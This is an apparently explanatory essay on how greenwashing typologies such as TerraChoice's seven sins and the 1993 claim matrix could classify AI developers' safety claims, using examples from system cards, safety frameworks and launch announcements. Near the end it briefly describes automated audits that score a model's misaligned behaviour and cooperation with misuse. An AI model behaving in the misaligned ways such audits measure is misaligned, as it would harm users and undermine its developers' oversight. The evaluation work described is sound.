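# Typologies of greenwashing and their use for classifying AI safety claims

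## What greenwashing means and what counts as an AI safety claim

Greenwashing means making a company or a product look better for the environment than it is. Researchers in marketing, management and communication have studied it for more than thirty years, and several have sorted misleading environmental claims into named types. The best-known scheme, TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), lists seven "sins", from the hidden trade-off to fibbing. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing consultancy, drew up the list for claims on consumer goods, such as "all natural" or "CFC-free".

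Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publicly tell customers, investors and governments that their models are safe, or safer than the previous ones, and that they test them carefully. Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025 as its most secure model yet. Just as a shopper cannot tell by looking at a paper towel how much of it came from recycled fibre, a user cannot tell from a conversation with a chatbot whether the same model would help a stranger plan an attack. Both have to rely largely on the seller's word. Critics of the AI industry have noticed this similarity and coined terms such as "safetywashing" and "machinewashing". It is less clear whether the categories of greenwashing also fit AI safety claims well enough for a reader to assign a sentence such as "our safest model yet" to a definite category and give reasons that another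 reader would accept.

### Origin and three definitions

The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld introduced the word "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) traces the term to a card he saw at a resort in Fiji. The card, decorated with the green arrows of the recycling symbol, invited guests to help save the planet by reusing their towels, while the hotel was expanding with little regard for its natural surroundings. *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from the American environmental group NRDC, adds that sensitive island ecosystems lay nearby and that reusing towels would also save the hotel money. The card could have been accurate, since washing fewer towels does save water, but Westerveld objected to the contrast between its message and the hotel's expansion.

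Later definitions of greenwashing treat such a case differently. TerraChoice's *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007), the first edition of its study, defines greenwashing as "the act of misleading consumers" about a company's environmental practices or the environmental benefits of a product or service. This definition depends on what the audience comes to believe. But TerraChoice counted both claims that were demonstrably false and claims that risked misleading their intended audience, without requiring proof that any particular shopper had been misled.

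*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) repeats that wording at one point but bases its analysis on another definition, the combination of "poor environmental performance and positive communication about environmental performance". This definition does not depend on what anyone believes. A firm with a poor environmental record is greenwashing if it speaks well of that record, but not if it stays silent.

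The third definition, from *Greenwashing Revisited* (Seele and Gatti, 2017), also requires someone outside the organisation to accuse it of presenting a misleading green message. Seele summarised the idea in the magazine Ticino Welcome with a German saying, "no plaintiff, no judge". Seele and Gatti partly wanted to account for unjust accusations, which earlier definitions had left out even though such accusations can also damage a company's standing. Their definition gives four cases, depending on whether the message is misleading and whether someone has accused the organisation.

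| | An outsider accuses the company | Nobody accuses the company |
|---|---|---|
| The message misleads | Greenwashing | Potential greenwashing |
| The message does not mislead | False greenwashing | No greenwashing |

Gatti and colleagues give the fruit company Chiquita as an example of false greenwashing. Critics in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden dismissed its announcements about using less pesticide as empty rhetoric. Some scholars thought it unrealistic of the critics to expect a very large grower to give up pesticides within weeks.

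The three definitions classify the hotel card differently. Under TerraChoice's definition, the answer depends on whether guests concluded that the hotel looked after its island, which was a false belief about the company's practices, or read the card as a note about towels and water, which was true. Under Delmas and Burbano's, the hotel was greenwashing even if every guest saw through the card, provided the expansion counts as poor performance. Under Seele and Gatti's, the card was only potential greenwashing when Westerveld read it and became greenwashing when he published his complaint, even if neither the card nor the building site had changed.

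Each definition has a drawback for anyone classifying statements. Under the accusation-based definition, the result depends on publicity, so a misleading sentence deep in a technical document does not count as greenwashing until somebody notices it. This definition is better suited to studying reputational damage than to analyzing texts. Delmas and Burbano's definition requires a line between good and poor performance. They acknowledge that performance is a matter of degree and divide firms into two groups for simplicity. Their definition also includes some honest statements, such as a coal company's truthful report of lower emissions at one plant, because the company has a poor record and is communicating positively. TerraChoice's definition avoids both difficulties but requires the classifier to judge what an ordinary reader would take a claim to mean, which people can reasonably disagree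 about.

### Intent

None of the three definitions requires an intent to deceive. TerraChoice wrote that its purpose was not to indict particular marketers, and described greenwashing as a problem that marketers and consumers were learning about together. Delmas and Burbano list optimistic bias and poor communication inside the firm among the causes, and either can produce a misleading claim without anyone lying. Andreas Rasche of Copenhagen Business School told NRDC that he often sees well-meant sustainability efforts fall short because of mismanagement or lack of expertise.

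Other scholars do require intent, including Seele and Gatti, who state in their 2025 book with Ludovico Conti that "genuine" greenwashing is always intentional. This is hard to reconcile with their 2017 objection that existing definitions put too much weight on the strategic intention to mislead. If greenwashing has to be deliberate, the fourfold scheme has no cell for a company that misleads by honest mistake and is then accused of greenwashing. Its message was inaccurate, so the accusation was not false, but the company did not mean to mislead anyone.

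A launch announcement might overstate a model's safety because its writer wanted to hide a bad test result, misunderstood the result, or never received it from the testing team. The published sentence could be identical in all three cases. An outside reader can compare the sentence with the evidence and conclude that it is misleading. Concluding that someone meant it to mislead requires other evidence, such as internal messages or the account of a person who was there. Placing a statement in a category of greenwashing therefore does not establish that its author intended to deceive.

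### How unsettled the definition is

Koch and Denner (2025) measured the disagreement over how to define greenwashing. They searched five databases in December 2023 for English-language, peer-reviewed articles on greenwashing and kept the 332 that defined the term. These articles, from 174 journals, contained 646 definitions. Koch and Denner then recorded which elements each definition mentioned.

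| Element | Share of the 646 definitions |
|---|---|
| Some form of deceptiveness | 72.4% |
| A gap between words and practice | 38.9% |
| A recipient, such as consumers or investors | 34.4% |
| Intent | 11.1% |
| An accusation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one definition can mention several elements. TerraChoice's wording agrees with the majority of definitions and Delmas and Burbano's with a large minority, while few definitions take the accusation-based view. Even the majority's definitions use nearly a hundred different terms for deceptiveness, most commonly "misleading".

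These figures show what scholars mention in their definitions, which is not always what they require. This matters most for intent. A definition that refers to lying already implies intent, and scholars who do not mention intent may assume it. So the 11.1 per cent figure for intent does not mean that all the other authors would accept accidental greenwashing. The figures also do not show which definition is best.

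Koch and Denner then offer their own definition of greenwashing: a discrepancy between environmental communication and actual practice in which an organisation portrays itself, its products or its processes as greener than they are, by communicating false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. The definition includes no condition about intent, accusers or consumers. It excludes greenhushing, in which companies present themselves as less green than they are. It is useful for classification mainly because it separates the result, a picture that is too favourable, from the means of producing it, and the four kinds of information it lists as means already form a small typology.

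### What a typology needs

A typology sorts cases into named types. A good one states its criteria, so that a second person can see why each case was classified as it was. Its categories do not overlap, and they cover every case within its scope, including the unremarkable ones. This last condition is easy to forget when the types are all faults. If a scheme has no category for acceptable claims, every claim has to be classified as some kind of fault.

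Seele and Gatti's table, in its 2017 form, meets these conditions well. Two questions with two answers each give four cells, and every case belongs in exactly one. But the table doesn't help with the harder task of deciding whether a message misleads in the first place. Koch and Denner's four means are more informative, but they overlap, since a claim can easily be both vague and selective. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the types of greenwashing in the academic literature are not mutually exclusive. A scheme can handle this overlap by allowing several labels for one statement or by setting which label takes priority, as long as the choice is stated.

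A scheme also has to specify what it counts. TerraChoice's first survey found 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products. All but one of the products had at least one fault, but less than 1 per cent of the claims were simply false, so the result looks different depending on whether one reports products or claims. The choice matters more for AI, where a single document can run to well over a hundred pages and contain many separate claims. It would be unfair to call the whole document misleading because of one sentence, but calling it sound because most of its sentences are accurate could overlook an important one that is not.

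### Where developers make safety claims

An AI safety claim is a public statement by a developer about the risks of its models or how it manages them. For example, a statement that a model refuses to write malicious code is a safety claim, but a boast that it writes better code is not.

Such claims appear in several kinds of document. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Launch announcements are shorter and reach many more people, and they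 may reduce a long set of test results to one adjective. Executives also make safety claims in testimony to legislatures.

The audience is therefore wider than the consumers in TerraChoice's definition. Legislators, investors, researchers and companies that build products on the models also read these documents. This difference is not a great obstacle to borrowing the concept, because only 19.7 per cent of the definitions Koch and Denner counted mention consumers, and about two-thirds specify no recipient.

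### Four kinds of statement

Safety claims differ in what would make them true, and this affects which categories can apply to them. Some state a fact about a model. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, according to its internal evaluations. Like a claim about the recycled content of paper, this concerns a quantity that someone with access to the models and the test questions could measure again. Google's phrase about its most secure model is also a factual claim, but nobody could check it without knowing what the model is secure against, and by which test. "Our safest model yet" leaves out the same details. It also compares the model only with the developer's earlier ones, so it could be true of a model that is still dangerous.

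Other statements describe a process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the company had spent more than six months on evaluations, external red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities before it released GPT-4. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The nearest case in TerraChoice's survey is the shampoo whose maker says the product was not tested on animals but offers no evidence. Company records or the outside testers could confirm a statement of this kind. Even a true statement does not show that the results were good, because long and careful testing can turn up bad ones.

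A promise concerns future conduct. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Nobody could check when the policy was published whether Anthropic would keep this promise, but readers could check whether the conditions were definite enough for a breach to be recognisable, and who had the power to change them. NRDC raises similar doubts about corporate net-zero pledges, many of which contain few specific or measurable near-term cuts.

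The last type of claim is the statement of purpose. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Such a statement contains little that can be measured. The bottled-water company BlueTriton relied on this when it was sued over its environmental marketing. According to NRDC, its lawyers argued that its description of itself as a company that cares about water "at its core" was "vague and hyperbolic", and so mere puffery. A statement of purpose can still mislead people about a company's priorities, but the evidence would have to come from the company's conduct over some years. Delmas and Burbano's comparison of a company's record with its communication therefore suits these statements better than a test of whether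 the sentence is true.

One sentence can make more than one kind of claim. If a developer writes that it tests every model thoroughly because safety is central to its mission, it has described a process and stated a purpose, but test logs would be evidence only about the process.

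## How the seven sins and the earlier claim matrix were built

TerraChoice derived its list of sins from claims on real products. In the spring of 2007 it sent research teams into six large stores, each a leader in its retail category, to record every environmental claim on the products there. For each claim the teams noted the product, the nature of the claim, any supporting information and any reference to further information. They recorded 1,753 claims on 1,018 products, which ranged from air fresheners to televisions. The teams ignored products without environmental claims, so the finding that all but one product committed a sin applies only to products with such claims.

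TerraChoice then compared the claims with published guidance on environmental marketing from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Canadian Consumer Affairs Branch and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. It listed the claims that were false or risked misleading people, then looked for patterns in the list. It called the six patterns it found the "Six Sins of Greenwashing".

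The sins describe claims that had already failed a test, so the list has no entry for a claim that passes. It also leaves out any way of misleading shoppers that did not appear on packaging in those six stores in 2007.

| Sin | What is wrong with the claim | Example from the survey | Count | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | It suggests that a product is green because of one attribute, or very few, and ignores other important effects | Paper promoted for its recycled content, with no attention to emissions from the mill | 998 | 57% |
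| No proof | No easily accessible evidence or reliable outside certification supports it | Household lamps described as energy-efficient | 454 | 26% |
| Vagueness | It is so broad or poorly defined that buyers will probably misunderstand it | "Chemical-free" garden insecticide | 196 | 11% |
| Irrelevance | It may be true but does not help anyone find a greener product | CFC-free shaving gel, decades after the law banned CFCs | 78 | 4% |
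| Lesser of two evils | It may be true within the product category but distracts from the harm done by the whole category | Organic cigarettes | 17 | 1% |
| Fibbing | It is false | Dishwasher detergent in a plastic container that claimed to be "100% recycled paper" | 10 | Under 1% |

### What the counts imply about the coding

TerraChoice's report gives a count for five of the sins but only a percentage for the hidden trade-off. The missing number, 998, comes from the company's press release, which appeared as iands.design's *New Study Finds Misleading Green Claims in 99 Percent of Products Surveyed* (2007). Both documents present the counts as numbers of products, but they are almost certainly numbers of claims. The six counts add up to exactly 1,753, the total number of claims:

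998 + 454 + 196 + 78 + 17 + 10 = 1,753

Dividing each count by 1,753 also gives the published percentages. The result is 56.9 per cent for the hidden trade-off and 25.9 per cent for no proof. Dividing these two counts by the 1,018 products would give 98 and 45 per cent.

The label counts add up to exactly 1,753, the number of claims, which suggests that the coders gave each claim one label. Extra labels would have raised the total and missing labels would have lowered it, so a mixture of the two could produce 1,753 only if they happened to cancel out.

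One label for every claim is hard to reconcile with the single product that committed no sin. According to a review of the TerraChoice report by Joel Makower, executive editor of GreenBiz.com, this was a paper product sold under a Canadian retailer's own brand. The product was in the survey because it carried an environmental claim, so at least one claim should have no label and the counts should add up to no more than 1,752. A claim with two labels elsewhere or a counting error would explain the difference, but neither the report nor the press release mentions the discrepancy.

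The discrepancy of one claim is trivial, but single labelling changes what the percentages mean. If a claim could have only one label, 11 per cent is the share of claims for which the coders chose vagueness over every other fault. The share that were vague may be higher, because many of the claims labelled as hidden trade-offs may have been vague as well.

TerraChoice's own examples show that the coders must often have faced such a choice. In the 2007 report, claims about recycled content illustrate three sins: hidden trade-off when a paper maker ignores the effects of manufacturing, no proof when a tissue maker offers no evidence, and vagueness when a wax paper maker does not state the percentage. A claim about one roll of paper towels could easily fit all three. Shampoos labelled "certified organic", for which nobody could find a certification, are an example of fibbing in the report and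 of no proof in the press release. TerraChoice published no rule for which label takes priority. A different rule could have changed the ranking of the sins for the same set of claims.

### The seventh sin and the later surveys

The second survey, TerraChoice's *Environmental Claims in Consumer Markets* (2009), was larger. Between November 2008 and January 2009, researchers visited big stores in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the 24 North American stores, they recorded 2,219 products with 4,996 claims and found only 25 products without a sin. TerraChoice reported this as a failure rate of "over 98%" and said the slight improvement since 2007 was not statistically significant.

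The survey added a seventh sin, "worshiping false labels", for products whose words or images give the impression that an independent body has endorsed them when none has. TerraChoice said it added the sin because consumers and experts had been asking for third-party certification, and some companies had responded by designing their own seals. One American brand of aluminium foil carried images that resembled certification marks but bore the name of the manufacturer's in-house environmental programme. TerraChoice found false labels on 23 per cent of the products in the survey.

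In 2007, the sin of fibbing already covered some similar cases, since most of the false claims misused or misrepresented a real certification. But a company that invents a seal might not name a certifier, and so might not print any false sentences. The seventh sin is therefore partly about visual presentation, whereas the original six are mostly about the content of a claim.

The coding had also changed by 2009. TerraChoice wrote that several air fresheners with a seal-like "CFC-free" mark fell under both false labels and irrelevance, so one claim could now be coded under two sins. The published figures also changed from shares of claims to shares of products. In the 2009 survey, 71.3 per cent of products had a hidden trade-off and 56.4 per cent lacked proof. These add up to more than 100 per cent because one product could be counted under several sins. They cannot sensibly be compared with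 the 2007 figures of 57 and 26 per cent.

In its third survey, in 2010, TerraChoice examined 5,296 products with 12,061 claims and found at least one sin on over 95 per cent of the products. The share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3 to 27.4 per cent in a year, which TerraChoice attributed at least partly to a change in how it had defined and applied the sin. Over the same year, the share with the sin of no proof rose from 56.4 to 70.1 per cent, largely because of claims that toys and baby products were free of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

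If a category can shrink by more than half partly because it was redefined, its boundary is not firm. Any claim about one environmental benefit leaves out others, and the classifier has to decide how many of them the seller should have mentioned. TerraChoice did tighten its procedure in 2010 by having two analysts judge each product independently and the project lead settle their disagreements.

### The headline figure and its critics

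The first survey's finding of 99 per cent attracted wide attention, but also doubts about whether the test was too hard. In 2007 TerraChoice applied a demanding standard, recording "no proof" whenever supporting evidence was available neither at the point of sale nor on the product's website. A manufacturer with a sound laboratory report would fail this test if it had not published the report. The "no proof" label therefore shows that a shopper could not check the claim, but not whether the claim was true.

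The sins of the hidden trade-off and no proof together accounted for 1,452 of the 1,753 claims, or 83 per cent, and a claim can have either fault without being false. TerraChoice wrote in 2010 that most greenwashing was exaggeration rather than falsehood, and advised shoppers to keep buying green products even if they suspected greenwashing.

Scot Case, a vice-president of TerraChoice and the report's principal author, had also worried about the result. He told Makower, in an interview in *Renouncing the Six Sins of Greenwashing*, that the team "immediately panicked" that it was being "way too strict". The team reviewed its standards and decided to keep them. Case defended them by saying that they came from official and independent guidance, and that twenty years of discussion had established what information consumers needed. He also pointed out that the survey judged companies' claims and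 did not measure how green the products were.

Makower first assumed that TerraChoice had set an impossible standard, then accepted in his 2007 review that it had asked only for basic facts. But he defined greenwashing as an intentional effort to misrepresent, and thought that much of what the survey found was "less sin than sloppiness". He was more critical by 2009, when Social Alterations' *Makower talks Greenwash* quoted him asking whether TerraChoice had set a standard that even well-intentioned companies could not meet, and had mixed imperfect claims with truly bad ones to make its point. He concluded that there was some truth in both this criticism and TerraChoice's complaint about manufacturers. A commenter on the article, "Jordan", added that a measure that puts 98 per cent of cases in one class does little to distinguish them.

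Case's appeal to official guidance is convincing for some of the sins. Under FTC consumer advice, a label must give the recycled share of a product unless the product or package is made entirely of recycled material. TerraChoice therefore had direct support when it faulted wax paper with an unspecified "recycled content". The sin of the hidden trade-off goes beyond that advice. A paper towel label with an accurate recycled percentage would satisfy the FTC's advice on recycled content, but TerraChoice could still fault the label for ignoring the energy and water used to make the towel.

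Official guidance also left gaps. Muse (2010), in *Advertisers' Adherence to the FTC's Green Guides*, compared published claims with the FTC's guidance on environmental marketing and found that claims the guidance did not mention were more numerous in 2006–2008, when TerraChoice ran its first survey, than in 1996–1998. TerraChoice had to rely on its own judgement for such claims, and in 2010 it listed "our own understanding of global best practice" among the sources of its tests.

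TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the result. It sold advice on environmental marketing and ran EcoLogo, a certification scheme for environmentally preferable products that the Canadian government founded in 1988. According to the 2007 press release, TerraChoice had managed the scheme and certified products under it since 1995. In August 2010, a standards organisation in the Underwriters Laboratories group bought a majority of the company. UL (2010) described TerraChoice as EcoLogo's exclusive manager, with more than 500 customers.

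The surveys helped promote these services. According to the press release, manufacturers could request an assessment and EcoLogo certification to find out whether their claims involved one of the sins. The 2007 report recommended EcoLogo and its competitor Green Seal to both shoppers and marketers. Reliable third-party certification also counted as proof, so a company worried about being accused could partly address the problem by buying certification from TerraChoice.

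Makower raised this conflict of interest in Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?*, a commentary on the third survey, and argued that the survey failed its own tests. TerraChoice had published only general findings, without supporting data or an independent check, so readers had to take its word for them, as shoppers did with an unsupported label. When Makower asked why the report named no products, TerraChoice's president, Scott McDougall, replied that naming them would distract from the lessons and might encourage a witch hunt. Makower thought even anonymous examples would have helped readers judge TerraChoice's standard. He suspected, for instance, that TerraChoice had faulted SC Johnson's Greenlist label because the company awarded it to its own products, although the programme behind the label had won a presidential award for green chemistry.

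TerraChoice's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the data, but it does not show that any particular label was wrong. One of the 2010 results counts against the suspicion that TerraChoice favoured its own customers. Only a little over 30 per cent of products certified by EcoLogo, Green Seal or the Nordic Swan scheme were free of sins, although TerraChoice recommended this kind of certification. This could mean that TerraChoice was impartial, or that hardly any product could meet its standard.

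TerraChoice's counting method also raised the headline figure, because one faulty claim was enough to fail a product. Products in the 2010 survey carried about 2.3 claims each. If a quarter of all claims were sound and faults occurred independently, a product with 2.3 claims would have a chance of 0.25^2.3, or roughly 4 per cent, of having no faults, which is close to the 4.4 per cent that TerraChoice found. Faults on one product are probably not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a failure rate above 95 per cent for products is compatible with a noticeably lower rate for claims.

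### The matrix of 1993

In 1991, long before TerraChoice's first survey, the marketing scholars Kangun, Carlson and Grove studied how many environmental advertisements contained misleading or deceptive claims, using a scheme that also allowed for honest ones. According to Matthes's (2019) review of the field, *Uncharted Territory in Research on Environmental Advertising*, they examined every issue of 18 magazines from 1989 and 1990 and distinguished three kinds of misleading claim: vague or ambiguous claims, omissions of important information, and outright lies. They found at least one misleading claim in 58 per cent of the green advertisements. Vague or ambiguous claims were the most common, followed by omissions.

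Two years later, the same scholars extended the scheme in *A Content-Analysis of Environmental Advertising Claims* (Carlson, Grove and Kangun, 1993), which combined two classifications in a matrix. One sorts claims by what they are about, and the wordings below illustrate its four basic types.

| Type of claim | What it is about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An environmentally friendly attribute of the product | "This detergent is biodegradable" |
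| Process | An environmentally friendly way of making it | "We recycle the water in our mills" |
| Image | The organisation's concern for the environment | "We care about the forests" |
| Environmental fact | The state of the environment in general | "Household waste is increasing every year" |

The other classification records whether and how the claim misleads. A claim can be vague, omit something important, be false, combine several of these faults, or be acceptable. The coder applies both classifications to every claim. "We care about the forests" would probably be a vague image claim, while a false statement about water recycling would be a false process claim. A claim with more than one subject can go into a combined type.

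Carlson and colleagues found that product claims and image claims were the most likely to be judged misleading. Matthes adds that the particular problem with both was vagueness or ambiguity. This may be because words such as "friendly" and "care" suit products and reputations, whereas a description of a manufacturing process usually has to mention something specific.

Keeping the two questions apart gives the matrix an advantage over the list of sins, because it has a separate type for statements about the company. TerraChoice defined greenwashing to include misleading people about a company's practices, but its researchers recorded only claims attached to products. The matrix's types also resemble the kinds of AI safety claim described earlier. Product claims are close to facts about a model and image claims are close to statements of purpose, but the matrix has no type for promises about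 future conduct.

Other researchers later used the categories. Polonsky, Carlson and colleagues (1997), in *International environmental marketing claims*, applied the four basic types to advertisements from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leonidou and colleagues (2014) examined 383 green magazine advertisements by multinational makers of industrial goods, again recording what the advertisements were about and whether their claims were acceptable.

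### Why an "acceptable" category matters

A scheme with no category for acceptable claims can show which faults are common among faulty claims, but not how common faulty claims are. Suppose 60 out of 100 claims are misleading in one year, 30 of them because they are vague, and some years later only 20 out of 100 are misleading, 10 of them because they are vague. Vagueness makes up half of the faults in both years, so someone who looked only at the shares of each fault would miss the improvement. TerraChoice partly avoided this problem by reporting the share of products without a sin, but its 2007 breakdown of claims lists all 1,753 as faults.

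Magazine advertising seems to have improved in this way. When researchers repeated the 1993 study on 433 advertisements from 2009 and 2010, they judged most of the claims acceptable, a result Matthes also reports. Matthes found a decline in deceptive forms of green advertising over time in other work as well, although studies differ on which types of claim are most common.

TerraChoice's second and third surveys, from about the same years, found sins on more than 95 per cent of products. This does not necessarily contradict the result of the magazine study, which counted claims in advertisements, while TerraChoice counted products and looked mostly at packaging in stores. The standards also differ. "No proof" was among the most frequent sins, but the matrix has no category for a clear and possibly true claim made without evidence. A coder could call such a claim acceptable or treat the missing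 evidence as an important omission.

The matrix is also less precise about true claims that mislead. "CFC-free" on a can of shaving gel is specific and accurate, so one coder might accept it, while another might object that it omits that every competing gel is CFC-free too. Every advertisement leaves something out, so a coder using the matrix has to decide which omissions matter. TerraChoice's categories give more guidance because they specify what was omitted. A hidden trade-off leaves out the product's other effects, an irrelevant claim leaves out that competing products have the same merit, and the lesser of two evils leaves out the harm done by the whole category.

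## Claims that fail on evidence: no proof, vagueness, false labels and fibbing

Four of TerraChoice's seven sins concern the evidence for a claim. "No proof" means a shopper cannot find the evidence, and "vagueness" means the claim is too unclear for anyone to know what evidence to look for. "False labels" imply an outside endorsement that does not exist, and "fibbing" is making an untrue claim. One sentence can have several of these faults, so a classifier does best to check for each separately.

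### No proof

TerraChoice looked for evidence at the point of sale and on the product's website. It accepted that a label has no room for a detailed scientific explanation, so it wanted the label only to direct shoppers to further evidence. Its rule covered where the evidence could be found, but not who had produced it or how good it was.

The sin of no proof is easy to confuse with fibbing. If a shampoo maker says it doesn't test on animals but offers no evidence, its claim is unsupported, but a critic would need evidence that the company did test on animals to call the claim a fib.

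An AI model's launch announcement and system card are the nearest equivalents of the shelf and the product website. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, claiming that it led on common benchmarks, but published no model card, Google's name for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported the omission and Google's first reply. The campaign group PauseAI later compiled a timeline, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covered events up to the end of August.

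| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released the model without a model card |
| 2 April | Stated that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained that it considered the model an "experimental" release |
| 16 April | Published a six-page model card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card, without saying who they were |
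| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Stated that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 |

TerraChoice's test applies to Google's assurance on 2 April that it had tested the model before release, but not to the missing document, which is not a claim, or to the boast about benchmarks, which is not about safety. Google published no evidence for the assurance over the next two weeks, so it had the fault of no proof during that time, even though Google may have done all the testing it described. The card of 16 April provided some evidence, although one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

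Evidence of outside testing was slower to appear. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that complained, among other things, that the card lacked substantive detail on external evaluations. Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute, and that it was keeping its public commitments. This confirmed that the institute had taken part, but Google did not provide any findings.

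Google's explanation that the model was experimental is weaker because more than a few testers could use it. According to PauseAI, the preview Google released in April was essentially the same model. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity might not get results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original model.

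OpenAI has also released products before or without such documents. It published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because that was "not a frontier model". Critics can reasonably object to this, and whether a company has broken a promise to publish is a separate question. But the sin of no proof applies only to claims, so it doesn't cover a developer that claims nothing about a model's safety. TerraChoice's teams skipped products without environmental claims for the same reason. Shoppers lose little when such products are left out, but the public may have more need of information about a powerful model whose developer stays silent.

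TerraChoice's rule is also easy for long documents to pass. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a project that grades AI companies on safety, breaks down the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the card's 122 pages, 36 covered tests for the most serious risks, 29 covered an assessment of the models' alignment, and two covered external evaluations. The card would easily pass TerraChoice's rule, even without the two pages on external evaluations, because passing does not depend on who did the measuring.

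The same is true of a light bulb whose maker publishes its own laboratory results. But a competitor can buy the bulb and measure how much electricity it uses. An outsider can question a released chatbot, but usually cannot examine its inner workings or test a version without safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers tries to deal with this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give those evaluators adequate access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code makes exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for companies that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

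A company that tests its own models also has a reason to find that they lack dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes this remark and adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. His account is a reason for outside checks, even if every published result was honest.

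A stricter version of the category would therefore record separately whether evidence exists and whether anyone independent produced or checked it. Google's documents have improved by both measures. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Across the industry, however, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

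Even a long document can leave a particular claim without support. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards for its next three major releases gave these tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its approach. It had published evaluations under that policy, and had given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capabilities. A claim by OpenAI to have assessed Astra's cyber risk would therefore pass TerraChoice's test. A claim to have assessed its risk of loss of control would need other evidence, because the Preparedness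 Framework contains no such assessment, according to the watchdog group the Midas Project.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should ideally produce "safety cases", as other safety-critical industries do. A safety case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a conclusion about risk. The paper calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A safety case would be more demanding than a system card because it would have to explain why the test results justify releasing the model, whereas a system card can list many results without that explanation.

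### Vagueness

A vague claim is one that its intended audience will probably misunderstand. TerraChoice advised shoppers to ask whether a claim's meaning was specific and self-evident and, if not, whether the seller had explained it. A brand could use a word like "eco" if it said what the word meant.

No proof is the sin closest to vagueness. If a company says without evidence that a lamp uses nine watts, the claim lacks proof, but measuring the lamp's power use would settle it. No measurement could settle whether the lamp is "eco-conscious" until the company says what it means by the term. Most vague claims also lack proof, so anyone classifying a claim should first check whether its meaning is clear.

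Developers often use "safe" and "responsible" vaguely. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to safety and security for its new model. The title gives no measure of either quality. "Safely" could mean that the model's dangerous capabilities stayed below Google's thresholds, that Google considered its safeguards strong enough, or that nothing went wrong during training. The title is vague on its own, but Google's safety report has separate chapters on misuse and loss of control, where narrower claims are possible. Whether the title should be classified as vague therefore depends on whether the classifier treats it as a separate claim or as a heading for the report.

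Anthropic made a more definite claim when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in its April 2026 *System Card*. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4a*, Anthropic called the model its "best-aligned" to date "by a significant margin". An aligned model is, roughly, one that acts as its developers intend and does not pursue harmful aims of its own. The claim is still a superlative, but Anthropic published results that readers can compare with it.

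One of the main measures was an automated audit, in which other AI models put the new model into simulated situations and scored its behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. hugobowne's *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, the best results among the models compared. By TerraChoice's rule for shoppers, Anthropic had given its claim a specific meaning, because "best-aligned" largely meant the lowest scores on tests of this kind.

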